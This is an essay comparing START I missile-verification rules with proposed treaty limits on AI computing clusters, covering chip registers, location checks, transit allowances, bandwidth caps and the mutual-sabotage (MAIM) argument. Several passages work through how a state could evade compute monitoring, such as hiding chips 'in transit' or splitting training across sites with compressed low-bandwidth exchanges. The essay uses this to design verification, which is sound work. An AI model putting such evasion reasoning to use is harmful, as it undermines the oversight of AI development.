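START I could limit launchers one by one because each could fire a missile by itself. A single AI chip can't train a frontier model, so the MIRI draft regulates clusters with more computing speed than 16 H100s, a threshold that a single GB200 rack would well exceed. Chips form one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a slower network.

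Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because that many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist would spend. They also calculated how long 16 H100s would take to reach the draft's limits on training. The figures below use their assumptions.

| Limit in the draft | Operations | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors must approve and monitor the run | 10²² | 7.3 days |
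| Ban on further training of an existing model | 10²³ | 73 days |
| Ban on any training run | 10²⁴ | 2 years |

MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) gives the same four numbers but defines a cluster more broadly. The older *Article II*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, measured clusters by computing speed alone. The *Summary* also covers any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s.

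The memory limit is meant to hinder split training, in which each site normally holds a full copy of the model. At 16 bits per number, the copy and the running averages that guide its training take about six bytes per parameter. A cluster with 1,280 gigabytes could therefore hold a model of about 213 billion parameters, a third the size of DeepSeek-V3. An owner could partly get around the limit by keeping the averages in ordinary computer memory, but training would be slower.

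Some readers of the draft thought a threshold of 16 chips was far too low. At the pace in the table, 16 H100s would need about 1,000 years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, and models trained on that scale have not caused a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues wanted a margin for better algorithms, which they say reduce the operations needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold a year. At that rate, in a little under six years, 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as Grok 4's training did. The draft would also restrict research on such algorithms. If those restrictions worked, a higher threshold would stay safe for much longer, so the low one mainly protects against their failure.

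### What a declared site would look like

START I's limit of 5 square km per restricted area would hardly constrain a data center. The limit kept launchers where satellites could photograph them, but satellites can't see chips inside a building. A boundary around chips would be useful mainly if inspectors could check everything that crosses it. Such a boundary would probably need a single fence, a few gates, and a list of every network cable that leaves the site. The closest model in START I is the rail garrison, which could have at most two entrances.

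Chips would not need a deployment area, since they are useless until they reach a prepared building.

The number of sites would matter more than their size. START I allowed each side at most 50 storage and repair sites for missiles. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, without a cap on storage sites, a fixed quota of inspections would have given no confidence that the sides were respecting the limits on spare missiles. The limit of 50 was loose, since neither side had more than ten such sites in 1990. The MIRI draft gives no number, but it forbids a state to spread its chips over more places than anyone could monitor, and lets the international body demand further consolidation. It also suggests that inspectors be able to reach any site within 12 hours from an airport with international flights.

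START I also capped each restricted area at ten launchers. Whether a cap per site makes sense for chips depends on the purpose of the agreement. A cap of 20,000 chips would keep any one site from training a frontier model alone, but a state with a million chips would need at least 50 sites, and it could link them. Scher and colleagues set no maximum because they want chips concentrated, which they say makes them easier to watch and easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. START I, by contrast, let launchers scatter in a crisis so that they could survive an attack. Without a limit on links between sites, the most useful cap for each site is probably just the number of chips its owner has declared there.

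### Notice of moves

START I let missile trucks patrol without notice so that their locations stayed hidden. That reason hardly applies to chips, because data centers are already visible and a state would give away much less by reporting every trip chips make between them.

The MIRI draft would require at least 14 days' notice before any transfer, domestic or international. The international body would have to approve the transfer, and inspectors could watch it. START I required only 24 hours' notice of a relocation, and the other side had no veto. Fourteen days would be reasonable for moving a 100,000-chip cluster, which could take a month anyway, but impractical for a single failed chip. If one chip in 20 needed replacing each year, a fleet of a million would produce about 137 failures a day. A monthly list could cover these, with separate advance notice for any shipment above perhaps 1,000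 chips.

START I's notices are a good template for what to report about AI chips. The U.S. State Department's *Notification Protocol* required notices to give the number, type and location of the items, the date of the change and, for mobile missiles, the serial numbers. A notice about chips should also give their computing speed, so that the register shows upgrades.

Technicians could move chips between racks at a site without filing a notice, as long as the site's total stayed the same. START I had a similar rule for missiles. It treated a missile that crews had taken out of its launcher as still in it, provided the missile stayed at the base and nobody had installed another. This kept the treaty from counting the same missile twice.

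The draft allows emergency transfers for safety or security reasons. The owner would report them as soon as practicable, and the international body would check afterward that they happened as described. This exception is much narrower than the one START I made for operational dispersals, during which a state could suspend inspections altogether.

### Why START I's 15 percent is too high

The easiest way to limit chips in transit would be to copy START I, which allowed each side to have up to 15 percent of its road-mobile launchers in relocation at once, for up to 25 days. Under the same rule, a country with a million chips could have 150,000 in transit at once, 50 percent more than the Colossus data center had when it opened.

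Suppose the owner sent 150,000 H100s to a prepared hidden site and claimed they were still in transit. At the pace Scher and colleagues assume for their 16-chip threshold, 25 days of training would give about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 320 times the level at which the draft bans training and nearly two-thirds of the estimate for Grok 4. Travel and installation would use up much of the 25 days, but even ten days of training would give about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations.

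AI chips can become more dangerous when they are gathered into one cluster, because a large cluster can finish in days a training run that a small one could never finish in practice. Missiles did not pose this problem. If the Soviets had hidden 45 launchers under cover of a relocation, each would have been only as dangerous as before.

A percentage also grows with the fleet. If the United States had ten million chips, an allowance of only 2 percent would be 200,000.

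### What ordinary maintenance would need

A better starting point is the number of chips that would be away from their racks if nobody were cheating. On average, this is the number that leave each year multiplied by the average number of days each is away, divided by 365.

The table applies this to a fleet of a million chips, using illustrative rates rather than measured ones. The middle case assumes a five-year chip life, 10-day deliveries and removals, a 5 percent annual failure rate, 30-day repairs and a month's supply of spares. The low case has the same chip life but assumes 3-day deliveries, 2 percent failures, 14-day repairs and 14 days of spares. The high case assumes a three-year life, 20-day deliveries, 10 percent failures, 60-day repairs and 60 days of spares.

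| Chips away from their racks | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips on their way in | 1,600 | 5,500 | 18,300 |
| Old chips on their way out | 1,600 | 5,500 | 18,300 |
| Chips under repair | 800 | 4,100 | 16,400 |
| Spares in storage | 800 | 4,100 | 16,400 |
| Total | 4,800 | 19,200 | 69,400 |
| Share of the fleet | 0.5% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

Normal operation would therefore need an allowance of about 2 percent, and even the high case would need less than half of START I's 15 percent. Google's simulations of training on 1.2 million chips assumed that every chip fails once a year. Most of those failures presumably need only a restart, but if every one needed a 30-day repair, about 8 percent of the chips would be under repair at any time.

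Companies replace chips in batches, so the number in transit would sometimes be well above the average. Ordinary traffic would stay under the limit, but an owner refitting a 100,000-chip hall could ask for approval to exceed it, with inspectors accompanying the shipments.

However, a 2 percent allowance would not be safe by itself. At the same pace, 19,200 H100s could reach the draft's 10²⁴ limit in about 15 hours. Any allowance large enough for maintenance would also permit a prohibited training run, so an agreement has to control what happens to chips in transit as well as limit their number.

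The way maintenance is organized could provide some of this control. If technicians repaired chips at the declared site, much as crews serviced missiles at their own bases, most repair shipments would be unnecessary. If owners kept spares in a storeroom with no powered racks, anyone who wanted to use them would have to move them first.

Broken chips are the other complication. The MIRI draft counts a broken chip as a working one until the international body certifies its destruction, and forbids salvaging its parts without permission. Otherwise an owner could report chips as broken and secretly repair them. START I treated mobile missiles in much the same way. The drawback is that broken chips would accumulate while awaiting certification. In the middle case, 50,000 chips fail each year. If none could be repaired and certification took six months, 25,000 would be waiting at any time, more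 than everything else in the allowance combined.

New chips would need their own limit. The draft would let the two leading powers cap yearly production at a level that allows for replacement and modest growth. Replacing a million chips that last five years takes 200,000 new chips a year. The cap should be on total computing speed, because replacing old chips with the same number of faster ones would add compute.

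### Half-empty halls

START I banned surplus garages for mobile missiles, the kind of spare shelter on which the MX plan had depended. A similar rule for data halls could bar a declared site from having power, cooling and rack space for many more chips than its register lists.

Suppose a site can power and cool 150 megawatts of IT equipment, but its listed chips need only 100. With as many chips per megawatt as the original Colossus, the spare 50 megawatts could run about 34,000 H100s. An owner who had stored chips elsewhere could install them soon after leaving the agreement. Building that capacity from scratch would take about two years, so a ban on surplus capacity would give other governments much more warning.

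The ban would matter less for preventing a shell game. The Air Force wanted to reshuffle its MX missiles within hours, whereas moving a large cluster takes weeks. If an owner had 20 identical halls and enough chips for five, inspectors could visit all 20 within a few days and be fairly sure they had not counted the same chips twice.

Owners could fairly object to a strict ban on empty halls, since a new hall stands empty until its racks arrive and a refit empties an old one. MIRI's plan also needs empty space, because Scher and colleagues expect that some facilities would have to expand to take in chips from smaller clusters. The ban could therefore begin only after consolidation was finished, which might take a while. The draft's text gives states 120 days, but according to its appendix, authorities could need up to two years to register the smallest clusters.

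An agreement could instead allow empty halls but count them as full, as START I did with empty launchers. If the agreement capped a country's total compute, an owner could keep a spare hall by giving up the same capacity elsewhere. Nobody would have to judge whether the owner had a good reason for the empty space.

Either version would make evacuation harder. An owner who expected an air strike could move chips only to a building that was already prepared, and the rule is meant to make such buildings scarce.

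### Limits on the links between sites

Rules about location do not affect training runs split across declared sites, because the chips stay where they are. A cap on a country's total compute would limit the size of the largest possible run, but the chips' owner could still spread that run over any number of declared sites. Only a limit on the network links between sites would interfere with splitting a run.

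The MIRI draft would let the international body restrict the bandwidth between chips, or between chips and the rest of their data center, so that inspectors could tell permitted inference from prohibited training. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one way to do this. A manufacturer or operator would group chips into fixed pods, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones outside it, and could adjust the bandwidth cap to match what the owner was permitted to do. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains, the owner could then argue that the pod has too little bandwidth to join a large training run, though it could still run finished models.

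The earlier two-site example suggests how low the cap would have to be. With each number compressed to four bits, one exchange of the trillion-parameter model is 4 terabits, and a slower link means more five-second steps between exchanges.

| Link between the sites | Time for one exchange | Steps between exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 25 gigabits per second | 2.7 minutes | 32 |
| 1 gigabit per second | 67 minutes | 800 |
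| 0.1 gigabits per second | 11 hours | 8,000 |

Google exchanged the whole model every 24 steps in its tests with little loss of quality, so a cap at the draft's 25-gigabit threshold would probably do little. A 1-gigabit cap would force the sites to train separately for much longer between exchanges, but heavier compression could remove that need. With the compression used for Covenant-72B, the sites could exchange the trillion-parameter model over a 1-gigabit link every 44 steps, though nobody has publicly shown that this works at that size. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that caps on links will lose much of their value because of such compression, and because an owner could break a large run into smaller tasks that each obey the limit.

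Lower caps would also hurt legitimate users. At 32 bits per token, a 1-gigabit link could carry about 31 million tokens a second before overhead. That would suit a site that only runs text models, but it would be far too slow for a site that produced video or for a general-purpose cloud data center that rented chips to customers with large datasets.

Even a very low bandwidth cap would leave much of reinforcement learning unaffected, because the computers generating the model's attempts at tasks need only an occasional copy of the model. A trillion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter would take about four and a half hours to send over a 1-gigabit-per-second link.

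Link limits at declared sites would not restrict undeclared clusters. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s, working together with no loss of efficiency, could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a week. The MIRI draft would count them as one cluster even if the connections between them were slow, so the run would be illegal, but enforcement would depend on detecting it.

*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, as the draft now does, or lower the 16-chip line, which would mean tracking more owners more closely. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leave the search to intelligence agencies. With Covenant-72B's compression, a cluster training the 213-billion-parameter model would upload an average of only about 39 megabits per second if it sent an update every 20 minutes. Downloading the updates of the other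 99 clusters would take almost 4 gigabits per second, which internet providers would notice much more easily. The owner could reduce the download traffic by having a central server merge the updates first.

The draft would also restrict research on training methods that work outside monitored facilities. That might slow further work on these methods, but Google and others have already published the basic ones.

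## Verifying how many chips there are and where

A rule that confines AI chips to declared sites works only if other governments can check the declarations. START I made declarations of mobile missiles checkable by tracking each missile from the factory gate to its destruction. Most of the treaty's tools have rough equivalents for chips, but few of those equivalents are ready to use.

| START I tool | Nearest equivalent for chips | Status in late 2026 |
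|---|---|---|
| Monitors at the missile factory's gate | Counting finished chips at packaging plants | Proposed, never tried |
| Serial numbers on missiles | Secret keys built into chips | In recent Nvidia chips, with doubts about their security |
| Shared database | International register of chips | Exists only in draft treaties |
| Launchers displayed for satellites | Location checks by signal delay | In commercial use on a small share of chips |
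| Short-notice inspections | Site visits and random sampling | Sellers visit customers, but rival states do not inspect each other |
| Witnessed destruction | Certified destruction | Exists only in draft treaties |

### Counting at the factory

American monitors at Votkinsk could watch a single gate because missiles are so large. An AI chip fits in one hand, so inspectors would have to count chips inside the plant.

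Inspectors would not need to visit many plants, because the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all the processors for the leading American AI chips. A packaging plant then joins each processor to stacks of fast memory, and technicians test the finished chip before it ships. The test is probably the best time to count chips, because the plant has to power up each one anyway and could record its identity then.

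Counting chips at an earlier stage would be less exact. Processors are made on silicon wafers, each of which holds roughly 60 the size of an H100's, and some are always defective. If a plant claimed that 70 percent of its processors worked when 80 percent did, it could hide one chip for every seven it declared. Inspectors could compare the declared total with deliveries of memory, since every finished chip needs several stacks of it and only a few companies make those stacks in large numbers.

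Chips would also have to be counted automatically because there are so many of them. Votkinsk never shipped more than dozens of mobile missiles a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-center chips in 2023, or about 11,000 a day.

In the same paper, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, checking where each one is and who owns it. Video cameras and hard-to-forge identifiers could help. Baker and colleagues consider this simpler than their other ideas that rely on equipment, but inspectors would still need access to the plants. A US-China agreement would need inspectors in Taiwan and in the mainland Chinese factories that make processors for Huawei.

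### Chip identities and registers

A cheater could have copied one missile's serial number onto another, but a chip can have an identifier that is harder to copy. The manufacturer can store a secret key in the chip, which uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a signature came from that chip, but can't forge one without the secret key.

The method depends on the key staying secret. Baker and colleagues describe the security record of such hardware as mixed at best, citing an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the protected-computing and identity features of Intel's and AMD's processors. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with software updates, but hardware flaws may require a new chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

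A register would list each chip's identifier, owner and location. Nvidia and the companies that build servers presumably have records of what they sold, and cloud companies keep inventories, but nobody has combined them for an international agreement. Baker and colleagues consider such a register helpful but not essential, since owners could instead declare how many chips they have at each site. But without identifiers, inspectors couldn't tell whether they were seeing the same chips at two sites.

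Such a register would also give a rival a list of targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted this risk when they told each other where their missile bases were. Large data centers are visible anyway, so a register would mostly expose the smaller ones.

### How location checks work

A chip that can sign messages can also help prove where it is. The check uses the fact that a signal takes time to travel:

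1. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 km from the server for each millisecond of the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is probably within 400 km. Even if the signal traveled through open air, where light is about 50 percent faster, the chip could not be more than 600 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds even at that speed.

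The owner can make a chip seem farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer, because the reply cannot travel faster than light. The exception is when someone has extracted the chip's key and used it to answer from somewhere else. The method suits export controls, where a seller wants proof that a chip is still in Singapore. It would be much less useful for proving that a chip had left a place, since a nearby chip could answer slowly.

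Real replies take longer than the ideal because cables don't run in straight lines, equipment along the way adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign. If a reply from a chip 100 km away takes 10 milliseconds, the server's measurement shows only that the chip is within 1,000 km. Using more servers narrows down the location, because the chip must be within the distance that each server's reply time allows.

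Nvidia has not published the error of its chip location estimates in kilometers. One of its officials said the results would be comparable to those of other internet-based location services, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes the method as a way to estimate which country a chip is in.

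Even identifying the country could be difficult near a border. Hanoi is only about 330 km from the Chinese city of Nanning, a difference of 3.3 milliseconds in reply time, which ordinary network delays could hide. An agreement on declared sites would need more precision, since one country may have several sites within 100 km of each other. Inspectors could install a server inside each site. A reply within 0.1 milliseconds would show that the chip was within about 15 km of the server, but the chip would have to sign the reply very quickly.

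These checks resemble START I's displays of launchers, but they would be faster and cover more. A server could send a query to every registered chip at once and should get responses in less than a second. But a chip without power or a connection can't respond, so an agreement would need to treat a long period without a response as a reason for a visit. Governments that keep military systems off outside networks would probably refuse these checks on those systems and have to accept more visits.

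### What Nvidia has shipped

In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software for monitoring the condition of the chips in a data center. It became generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The customer installs an open-source program that reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. The software works on Nvidia's three most recent generations of chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but it cannot cryptographically confirm the identity of Hopper chips, which include the H100.

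In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring new official cloud partners in Southeast Asia to use the software. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses it.

On November 30 Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-center chips, which is about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the industry has made. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers to check that chips were still where they were allowed to be. TecnoAndroid reported that Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*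 reported that it had not disclosed penalties for breaking it.

A company that intends to smuggle chips is unlikely to install the software on them. Nvidia can still notice that some chips aren't reporting if it knows how many it sold to a customer and how many of those report. It could then send someone to visit the customer or refuse to sell it more chips. Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang* reports that Bloomberg found evidence of restricted Blackwell chips in a Chinese data center, so the controls in place before the new requirement evidently had gaps.

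Another weakness of the software as a tool for an international agreement is that an American company wrote it and runs the service behind it. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, China's cybersecurity agency had already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its products. Nvidia denies that there are any. China also could not be expected to rely on Nvidia's word about American data centers. Both governments would need to examine the software and run some of the servers themselves. Huawei's chips would need a similar system, and Baker and colleagues report that Huawei has at least announced plans for some of the underlying security features.

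### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop American chips from reaching China through other countries. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act let the Commerce Department choose whether to require location tracking, though news reports often describe the bill as requiring it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's definition of an acceptable security mechanism, which includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as well as technical features. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says that the bill requires location verification, but this account comes from a press release by the bill's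 supporters. ZDNet Korea says that the bill doesn't force companies to install location tracking or a remote off switch, which fits the text better. The Commerce Department could also waive parts of the law if it thought they would harm American competitiveness.

Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler could move things before the auditors came. She is right, and START I's negotiators avoided the problem by letting the inspecting side choose the time and place at short notice.

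The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, but Nvidia made its own location software mandatory for some customers in November 2026, so the industry's objection now looks weak for newer chips.

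The Chip Security Act would require chips sent abroad to have some mechanism for tracking their location or monitoring inventories. In early December, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, though it had not when she wrote. The committee's version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, which could mean December 2027.

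The bill covers only chips that leave the United States. It would not help China check American data centers, or help anyone check Chinese chips in China. It could still be useful practice, because companies would have to build and run the tools on a large scale.

Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information. The Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

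### How soon verification could be ready

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself. Three depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The other three are security features in the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use.

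The layers that depend on people could begin quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that vetted and watched its staff. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheater could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, but they don't estimate how long that progress would take. A precise system might also need a sensor or recording device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

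Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could in about five years if governments made a serious effort. Much of the work would go into special verification hardware and a data center that both sides trust to run checks without exposing secrets. The estimate is cautious in one respect, because it assumes that companies can train large models across many sites with little loss, so the rules must cover small data centers too.

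Both groups mainly studied how to verify what chips are doing. Counting and locating chips is easier because inspectors don't need to see anyone's models or data. A basic register of chips, checked by inspection visits, could therefore start in less than five years, though it would still have to deal with undeclared chips.

### Checking a sample of declared chips

Suppose a state declares a million chips, but 1 percent of them are not where the register lists them. Inspectors choose chips from the register at random and check whether each one is there. If a share m of the chips is missing, the chance that n checks find at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. With 1 percent missing, 300 checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.951). If only 0.1 percent are missing, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

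The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the fleet, as long as the fleet is much larger than the sample. With 1 percent of chips missing, 300 checks would work as well for ten million chips as for one million. The table shows how many checks inspectors need as the missing share gets smaller. It also shows how long the missing chips, if they are H100s, would take to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training.

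| Chips missing from a million | Random checks for 95% confidence | Time for the missing chips to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 12 days |
| 100 | 29,500 | 4 months |
| 16 | 171,000 | 2 years |

Sampling therefore suits an agreement concerned with thousands of chips, the scale Baker and colleagues had in mind, but not the draft's threshold of 16 chips. If each check took 15 minutes, one inspector would need about two weeks of work for 300 checks and more than 20 years for 171,000.

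Travel adds to the work. If the million chips are spread evenly over 50 sites, a random sample of 300 includes about six chips at each site, so inspectors would have to visit nearly all 50. Visiting only five sites and checking 60 chips at each would save time, but if the owner had taken all 10,000 missing chips from one site, inspectors would have only a 10 percent chance of going there. Location checks could solve much of this problem, because a server can check 300 chips at 50 sites remotely. Inspectors would then visit a few sites to confirm the results.

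Inspectors would also need to confirm each chip's identity. In a case brought in March 2026, American prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors, according to Exame. No court has ruled on the allegations, but replicas could clearly fool a simple count of boxes. A check that required each chip in the sample to sign a random number would be much harder to fool.

If repairs and late paperwork left the register with the wrong location for 0.2 percent of chips, a sample of 3,000 would find about six mismatches even if nobody was cheating. Inspectors would need to follow up each one, and perhaps count every chip in a hall where they found several. Poor records would also make real violations easier to hide, so the agreement might penalize large errors whatever their cause.

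### Chips that nobody declared

Sampling can test only the chips on the list. Suppose the same state owns 1.2 million chips, declares 1 million, and keeps every declared chip where the register lists it. Even if inspectors checked every declared chip, they would find no discrepancy and learn nothing about the other 200,000.

The Americans faced this problem with missiles that the Soviets might have hidden before START I's count began. Baker and colleagues explain that a state wanting to cheat will choose the method least likely to expose it, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest part. A 95 percent chance of noticing missing declared chips offers little protection if the chance of finding a secret data center is 20 percent.

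To estimate the undeclared stock, inspectors would have to add up all the chips ever made, subtract the ones that owners had destroyed, and compare the result with the declarations. An error of 5 percent in the production total would be about a million chips, 100 times the gap that 300 random checks can reliably detect.

A million is also roughly the number of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect analysts would fail to trace. Inspectors did better at tracing Iraq's Scuds, partly because they had delivery records. Chip makers have sales records too, but chips often pass through server builders and resellers, and owners have not had to report the ones they scrapped.

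Smuggled chips may make the gap bigger. Analysts can trace a chip to the company that bought it without knowing that the company sent it elsewhere, so they probably count some smuggled chips as traced. Public estimates are mostly in dollars, so the table converts them at $31,000 to $42,000 a chip, based on the price of H100s in 2025 and Epoch AI's price for a rack of newer chips.

| Case | Value | Approximate number of chips |
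|---|---|---|
| Servers that prosecutors say one scheme sent to China in a few weeks of 2025 | $510 million | 12,000–16,000 |
| Everything the same scheme's intermediary bought in 2024 and 2025 | $2.5 billion | 60,000–80,000 |
| Eight reported smuggling networks, at the minimum of $100 million each | $800 million | 19,000–26,000 |
| Purchases by Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation | $4.6 billion | 110,000–147,000 |

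The first and third rows are the best evidence of smuggling. They suggest that tens of thousands of chips were smuggled, though the eight networks may include the scheme in the first row. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Tom's Hardware quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there. If every chip that Megaspeed and the intermediary bought had been smuggled, the total would be about 170,000 to 230,000. That is an extreme assumption for these cases, but there may be others that nobody has found.

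At the start of an agreement, then, the uncounted stock might be around a million chips, plus perhaps tens of thousands to a couple of hundred thousand that smugglers had diverted from known buyers. Both figures are rough, and many of the chips would belong to owners with nothing to hide or would already have been thrown away. But if one state secretly had 200,000 H100s and could power them all, it could do as much computation in about a month as Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4.

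Finding them would mostly be a job for intelligence agencies and informants. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects involve many people, any of whom might talk. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529. A secret project could use fewer people, and AI systems that write code may reduce the number further. Inspectors could also copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks the design of nuclear plants during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's other methods as possible models for AI.

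Counting new chips at the factory would at least keep the uncounted stock from growing. Hidden chips, like hidden missiles, would also wear out. If they last five years and their ages are evenly spread, only a fifth would be left after four years. But if Scher and colleagues are right that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, each remaining chip would by then achieve 81 times as much. Together they could train a model that would have needed about 16 times the whole hidden stock at the start. The hidden chips would still fall behind the newest declared data centers, but an agreement to keep every state below a fixed level of AI ability would become harder to enforce each year.

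## Would AI powers accept such limits

START I let each superpower count the other's mobile launchers without making them easy to destroy, since the launchers could leave their garages on any day and scatter across the country in a crisis. A limit on dispersing AI compute would be fairly similar if governments only wanted to count chips or slow the growth in their number. It would be very different if they wanted to keep AI projects open to sabotage, because each government would be promising to leave its most valuable computers where a rival could disable them.

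The abandoned proposals to ban mobile missiles were closer to a promise of that kind, because a ban would have kept ICBMs in silos that accurate warheads could destroy. But Reagan's officials wanted a ban mainly for other reasons.

### The argument for mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM both as a description of the situation rival states are already in and as something those states should maintain. Their argument has four steps:

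1. A state that alone had superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) might be able to neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too.
2. Those rivals therefore have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeds.
3. They also have the means. Spies and hackers can get into most AI companies, and nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles.
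4. A government that expects sabotage won't try for a monopoly in the first place.

They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that each do research at 100 times human speed. Even if research as a whole sped up only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year.

Under mutual assured destruction, the superpowers' cities were exposed to attack, but enough missiles on each side would survive to retaliate. The 1972 treaty on missile defenses kept the cities exposed, while START I's movement rules helped the missiles survive. In MAIM, data centers are the exposed targets, as cities were. START I's permission to disperse missiles is therefore a poor precedent for dispersing data centers, because it protected the weapons used to retaliate rather than the targets.

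Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder so that each side can judge how far the other has gone. Dispersing compute would protect it much better against some of these attacks than against others.

| Step on the ladder | Examples | Likely effect of dispersing the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages | Small, since one hacked account may reveal the whole project |
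| Covert sabotage | Degrading a training run, making chips fail more often | Small if all the sites run the same software |
| Overt cyberattack | Attacking cooling systems or power plants, deleting code | Moderate, since there are more cooling and power systems to attack |
| Physical attack | Striking data centers or their power plants | Large, since training can continue at the surviving sites |
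| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centers, threatening other assets | Small, since the threat extends beyond AI |

Dispersal helps most against physical attacks, which Hendrycks and colleagues think states probably won't need. If hackers can corrupt a training run through its code, spreading the chips across many buildings does little to protect it. A limit on dispersal would then matter mainly if hacking failed, and governments might not give up much to get one.

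Hendrycks and colleagues propose building large AI data centers far from major cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not kill people nearby. This would restrict where data centers are built but not how many. A strike that kills fewer people is also easier to order, so an owner might feel safer building in a suburb.

Hendrycks and colleagues want more transparency, partly to protect ordinary AI services. A government that can't tell a data center training a dangerous model from one answering customers' questions may attack both. They suggest that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections, which they compare with the Open Skies Treaty. Under that treaty, countries flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to show that nobody was hiding missile deployments. AI systems might carry out the inspections, since they could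 read a project's code on site and report only whether it complied.

They expect AI inspectors to be useful "in the far future", when AI development needs less concentrated computing. That change has already begun, as Microsoft and Google have linked distant sites for training.

### Whether states could rely on sabotage

MAIM's critics mostly doubt that it would deter anyone. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which may seem worth a war. An owner could also make a project hard to detect by burying it or spreading it over many sites. Even the effects of a successful strike might not last, because the owner could rebuild or move the training elsewhere.

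They also think the attacks can be deterred. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader considering an attack on an American data center would have to weigh the risk of nuclear retaliation against the risk of American dominance, which might never happen.

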